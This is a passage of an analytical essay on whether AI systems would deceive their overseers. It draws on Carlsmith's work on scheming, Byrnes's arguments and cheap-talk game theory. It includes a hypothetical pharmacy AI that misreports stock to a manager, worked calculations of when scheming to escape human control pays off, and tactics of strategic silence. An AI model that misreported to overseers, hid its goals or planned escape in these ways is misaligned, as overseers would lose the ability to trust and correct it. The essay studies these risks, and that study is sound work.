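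These emails would be full of deliberate lies, but the AI need not know that it is an AI, that anyone is training it or that a company is watching. It needs a goal only for as long as the fraud takes. Deceptive alignment is much more specific, because it also requires a secret goal and an understanding of the training process. Byrnes takes no position on how likely deceptive alignment is, but he argues that there is a far stronger case for expecting powerful AI to deceive people sometimes, unless developers do something specific to prevent it.

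He reasons that almost any goal is easier to achieve if one is willing to deceive people when it helps. Honesty often works best, but a capable system will find the cases where it doesn't.

The cheap-talk model suggests one qualification to Byrnes's argument, since the adviser would do better if she could commit to honesty and prove it to her client. But this works only if other people can distinguish an agent that won't lie from one that merely says it won't, so the argument still holds where they can't.

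### Would the goal last long enough?

In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) examines the more specific possibility that an AI performs well in training as part of a plan to gain power for itself or other AIs later, which he calls scheming. His gut estimate of the probability is about 25 per cent for a somewhat better-than-human system that pursues goals coherently, understands its situation and has been through standard training on long, varied real-world tasks.

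Carlsmith's main reason for concern is that performing well in training may be a good way to gain power, and if it is, a very wide range of goals would give a system reason to do it. A system that wanted paperclips and one that wanted staples would both behave well for the time being. The argument assumes that the system makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, which Carlsmith says is not an innocuous assumption.

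The plan also requires two things that the pharmacy system didn't need. The AI must have a goal that concerns what happens after the period on which its training reward is based. It must also expect that performing well now will serve that goal later, which usually means expecting training to leave the goal intact.

Carlsmith doubts that it would. He imagines going into the desert to stack bricks for a million years to earn a fortune that he will give to charity. Throughout, a machine adjusts his brain to make him better at the work. He might well emerge obsessed with bricks, or at least preferring different charities. Training likewise keeps adjusting an AI that already performs well, and the AI's goals may be hard to separate from the skills that training is improving.

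He credits a further problem to Katja Grace. Once a system performs well only to gain power later, the content of its goal makes no difference to its score. Training then does nothing to hold that goal in place. It could drift from paperclips to staples, and the system would no longer have the goal it had been waiting to pursue.

Even if an AI's goal survives, an AI with that goal must eventually gain power. If GPT-6 were too weak to escape human control and GPT-8 were strong enough, GPT-6 would have to influence the goals of GPT-7, and GPT-7 would have to influence those of GPT-8.

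The effects of these doubts multiply. Suppose, for illustration, that a system gives its goal a 50 per cent chance of surviving training, gives an escape a 10 per cent chance of success, and expects its goal to receive 40 per cent of the resulting power. The product is 0.02, so full control must be worth more than 50 times whatever the system gives up by performing well. A system with modest ambitions would not perform well for this reason, but one with vast ambitions might, especially if it gave up little by doing so.

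Carlsmith also considers how scheming could benefit a system even if it couldn't protect its exact goal. Different AIs might agree to share power, or might already have similar goals. A system might also value the survival of its successors, whatever their goals. He finds cooperation and similar goals the most worrying, but notes that some of these scenarios require quite specific goals, which weakens the claim that almost any goal would motivate scheming.

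In most of economics, the sender's preferences are fixed. Training, however, can change an AI's preferences in response to its behaviour, which UK AISI lists as an important difference. The threat of retraining gives an AI a reason to hide an unwelcome goal, but it also makes a long-term plan less attractive, because developers may change the goal anyway.

### Where would a long-term goal come from?

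The games assume the misaligned type's goal, and whether training would produce such a goal is a separate dispute. Carlsmith gives some weight to a counting argument. Many possible goals would lead a system to perform well in order to gain power later, while few would give it a direct reason to perform well. If training picked more or less at random from the goals that lead to high scores, it would probably pick one that led to scheming.

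But training may not pick at random. Carlsmith compares the question to guessing where Bob went for dinner. If Bob prefers Mexican food, we can't infer much from the area having ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one. Carlsmith therefore relies only on a looser version of the argument: there seem to be many ways for a system to end up scheming, so the possibility deserves significant weight unless something in training works against it.

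The post by Byrnes links to an argument that the probability of deceptive alignment is below 1 per cent because of the order in which a system learns. Language models first learn from enormous amounts of text, which teaches them what instructions and ethical norms are before they pursue any goal. When later training begins to give them goals, it is easier to direct them towards a concept they already have than to build a rival goal and a plan to conceal it.

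According to the same argument, training can't easily produce the necessary foresight, because it changes a system in small steps that each improve the current score. Caring slightly more about the future would lower that score a little without making deception worthwhile, because the opportunity would still be too far away. Developers would therefore have to train systems on very long tasks to give them very long-term goals, and by then the systems would already have learned the right goals.

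Carlsmith takes the point about small steps seriously, but notes that people once made the same objection to the evolution of eyes. He adds that goals may not come with time limits by default, and that developers have commercial reasons to train systems on long tasks, such as making money for a company over the next year. The argument from order is strongest if developers begin with short tasks and reward what they want. If they reward what only looks good, as in the example with hidden error messages, the system may learn the wrong goal no matter how well it understands the right one.

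Even if this argument is right about how unlikely deceptive alignment is, the pharmacy system still has a reason to report 90. That reason doesn't depend on a secret goal, because the system has exactly the goal its developers trained it to have.

### What if the system doesn't know its own type?

In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, as in most of these models, the agent knows its goals and abilities before it reports anything. Real systems may lack this knowledge, and how much that matters depends on what they are reporting.

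A system that wants an extra delivery can report 90 boxes every month without knowing how many there are. If it doesn't believe the number is false, it isn't lying in Sobel's sense, but the manager is no better informed.

Concealing a goal is different, because a system has no reason to hide a goal it thinks its developers share. The argument for a very low probability uses this point. A system may follow a flawed version of its developers' wishes and mistake it for what they actually want. It will then sincerely report that it is aligned, and because it isn't concealing anything, its mistakes will show up in training, where the developers can correct them.

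A system may also be unsure whether it is misaligned. Suppose that hiding evidence about its goals raises a misaligned system's payoff by 6, and lowers an aligned system's payoff by 2 because its developers can no longer correct its errors. If the system thinks it is misaligned with probability r, it expects to gain from hiding the evidence only when 6r > 2(1 − r), or when r is above one quarter. Uncertainty can therefore stop a misaligned system from misreporting when it would have gained by doing so, and can lead an aligned system to hide evidence when it would have been better off disclosing it.

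### What if it misjudges the overseer?

The pharmacy system knew that the manager counted the boxes one month in ten. Suppose instead that it believes this but she actually counts them half the time. It will go on reporting 90, although this now causes three extra days of shortage on average. If she counted them one month in ten but the system believed she did so half the time, it would tell the truth, even though lying would have worked better. We can use the argument to predict what a system will do given its beliefs, but not to establish whether misreporting really is its best policy.

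Language models can evidently misjudge whether deception will help them. In bidding contests reported in *Evolving Deception* (2026), agents often deceived even when nobody had mentioned deception. Telling GPT-5 that deception was allowed raised a measure of how much deception there was from 0.64 to 0.78, but it did not lead to more wins, and win rates stayed below 12 per cent. *Evolving Deception* suggests that the agents mistook inventing more for being more persuasive. They may also have read the permission as a hint about what the experimenters wanted. A safeguard that works by making lies unprofitable may therefore fail against a system that lies even when it gains nothing by it.

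A system can't always work out how an overseer will respond by reasoning better, because a cheap-talk game can have several equilibria and the usual tests don't narrow them down to one. *Persuasive Selection in Signaling Games* (2025) proposes a new test, but that test doesn't single out the most informative equilibrium in the Crawford-Sobel model either. Even a perfect reasoner would need evidence about how its overseer interprets reports, such as a record of her past decisions.

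### What if it won't lie?

The calculation so far gave no weight to honesty itself. Suppose the system avoids lying as though each lie added three days of shortage. The false report would have prevented 2.6 days, so the system now tells the truth. But if an extra delivery prevented eight days instead of four, a false report would prevent 6.2 days, and the system would lie. With any finite aversion to lying, the system will still lie if the benefit is large enough.

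An absolute rule against false statements has no exceptions, but it may still allow silence. Suppose the system can withhold the number of boxes but can't misstate it, and the number is below 100 in half of all months. The system will report the number whenever it is below 100. A manager who understands this will take silence to mean that there are at least 100 boxes, so the system gains nothing by withholding the number.

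Silence becomes useful to the system if it could have an innocent explanation. Suppose the system's counter fails one month in five, regardless of the stock. When the system is silent, there is then a one in six chance that there are fewer than 100 boxes, and the manager may decide to order more if shortages are serious. The system can therefore influence her without saying anything false. A rule meant to prevent deception has to cover what the system withholds as well as what it says.

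Many people in the experiments gave up money to stay honest, so goals and constraints can coexist. The models don't address whether developers can give an AI a lasting constraint of this kind, which is an empirical question. Byrnes presents his prediction as what to expect without measures to instill one, and he allows that they may exist.

Experiments with games may also understate a system's restraint. *Four Bridges* (2026) studies a game in which every agent is told to maximise its score and one is also told that its knowledge is secret. The paper notes that dishonesty is rational under these rules but no less deceptive for that. It adds that a model that treats the situation as a game may give less weight to the consequences of deceiving than it would in real use.

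### How hard is it to work out the best lie?

The manager's habits are fixed and the pharmacy system knows them, so it can choose between reporting 120 and 90 by comparing two numbers. With 1,000 possible reports it would have to compare 1,000 numbers, which is still easy.

Finding an equilibrium can be much harder, because the sender's and receiver's policies must each be a best response to the other. *Algorithmic Cheap Talk* (Babichenko, Talgam-Cohen and colleagues, 2023) studies this problem for games with a finite number of states and actions. One equilibrium is trivial to find, because there is always a "babbling" equilibrium, in which the sender's messages carry no information and the receiver ignores them. But finding the equilibrium that is best for the sender is NP-hard. This means a method that solved every case reasonably quickly could also be used to solve a huge class of other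 problems for which no fast method is known. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

The proof turns a logic puzzle into a cheap-talk game. The puzzle contains statements such as "x₁ or x₂ or not x₃", and the aim is to mark as many variables as possible true or false without making any statement false. In the game, the sender chooses which states to group under the same message. She earns 1 in each state that she groups with others standing for the same variable and value. Each statement also has its own state, where she loses 7 unless she groups that state with unused states that make the statement true. To find her best equilibrium, she has to solve the puzzle.

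Approximation doesn't always help. With payoffs between 0 and 1, it is NP-hard to guarantee a result within 1/113,792 of the best. Rougher approximations might still be easy to find, but Babichenko and colleagues also prove that it is hard even to decide whether the sender can do better than babbling. The same is true for the receiver, so an overseer may be unable to work out whether any equilibrium would give her useful information.

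The difficulty disappears in some cases that matter for oversight. If the receiver has only two actions, the sender can find her best equilibrium in time proportional to the number of states. She recommends whichever action she prefers in each state and checks whether the receiver would obey. If he wouldn't, she can't do better than babbling. The financial adviser's policy has this form, and so would that of an AI whose overseer can only approve or refuse. The problem is also manageable with only a few states. And if the sender can commit to a disclosure rule in advance, she can find the best one quickly using linear programming.

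*Avoiding the Worst* (2026) surveys results showing that trial and error can also fail to lead players to an equilibrium. Even in a class of games that always have an equilibrium in which nobody randomises, players who keep switching to their best responses may need a number of steps that grows exponentially with the size of the game.

These results concern the hardest cases, and typical ones may be much easier. They give reason to doubt that real systems will play the exact equilibrium of a complicated game. But they are a weak objection to the six premises, which require only that the system find a false report that works better than the truth against the overseer it faces. UK AISI therefore wants research on agents with limited reasoning, alongside predictions based on ideal equilibria and on how current models behave.

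Even an easy calculation takes up time if a system has to repeat it constantly. Suppose one report in 1,000 offers an opportunity worth 2.6 days of shortage. Checking every report for one then gains an average of 0.0026 days per report, and the system does better not to check if checking slows its other work by more than that. Carlsmith similarly argues that a scheming system may score lower in training than one that simply does the task, because it has to keep working out how good performance serves its distant goal and watching for a chance to act.

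Some people argue that scheming has an offsetting advantage, because it allows training to settle on a simpler goal. Carlsmith thinks this advantage is tiny. If a large model used 1 per cent of its capacity to represent 10,000 concepts, a concept such as honesty would take up only a millionth of its total capacity, and a schemer needs the concept anyway to pretend to be honest. He guesses that the extra reasoning scheming requires is a larger disadvantage, and that developers could increase this disadvantage by putting systems under time pressure. He also allows that both effects may be too small to influence what training produces.
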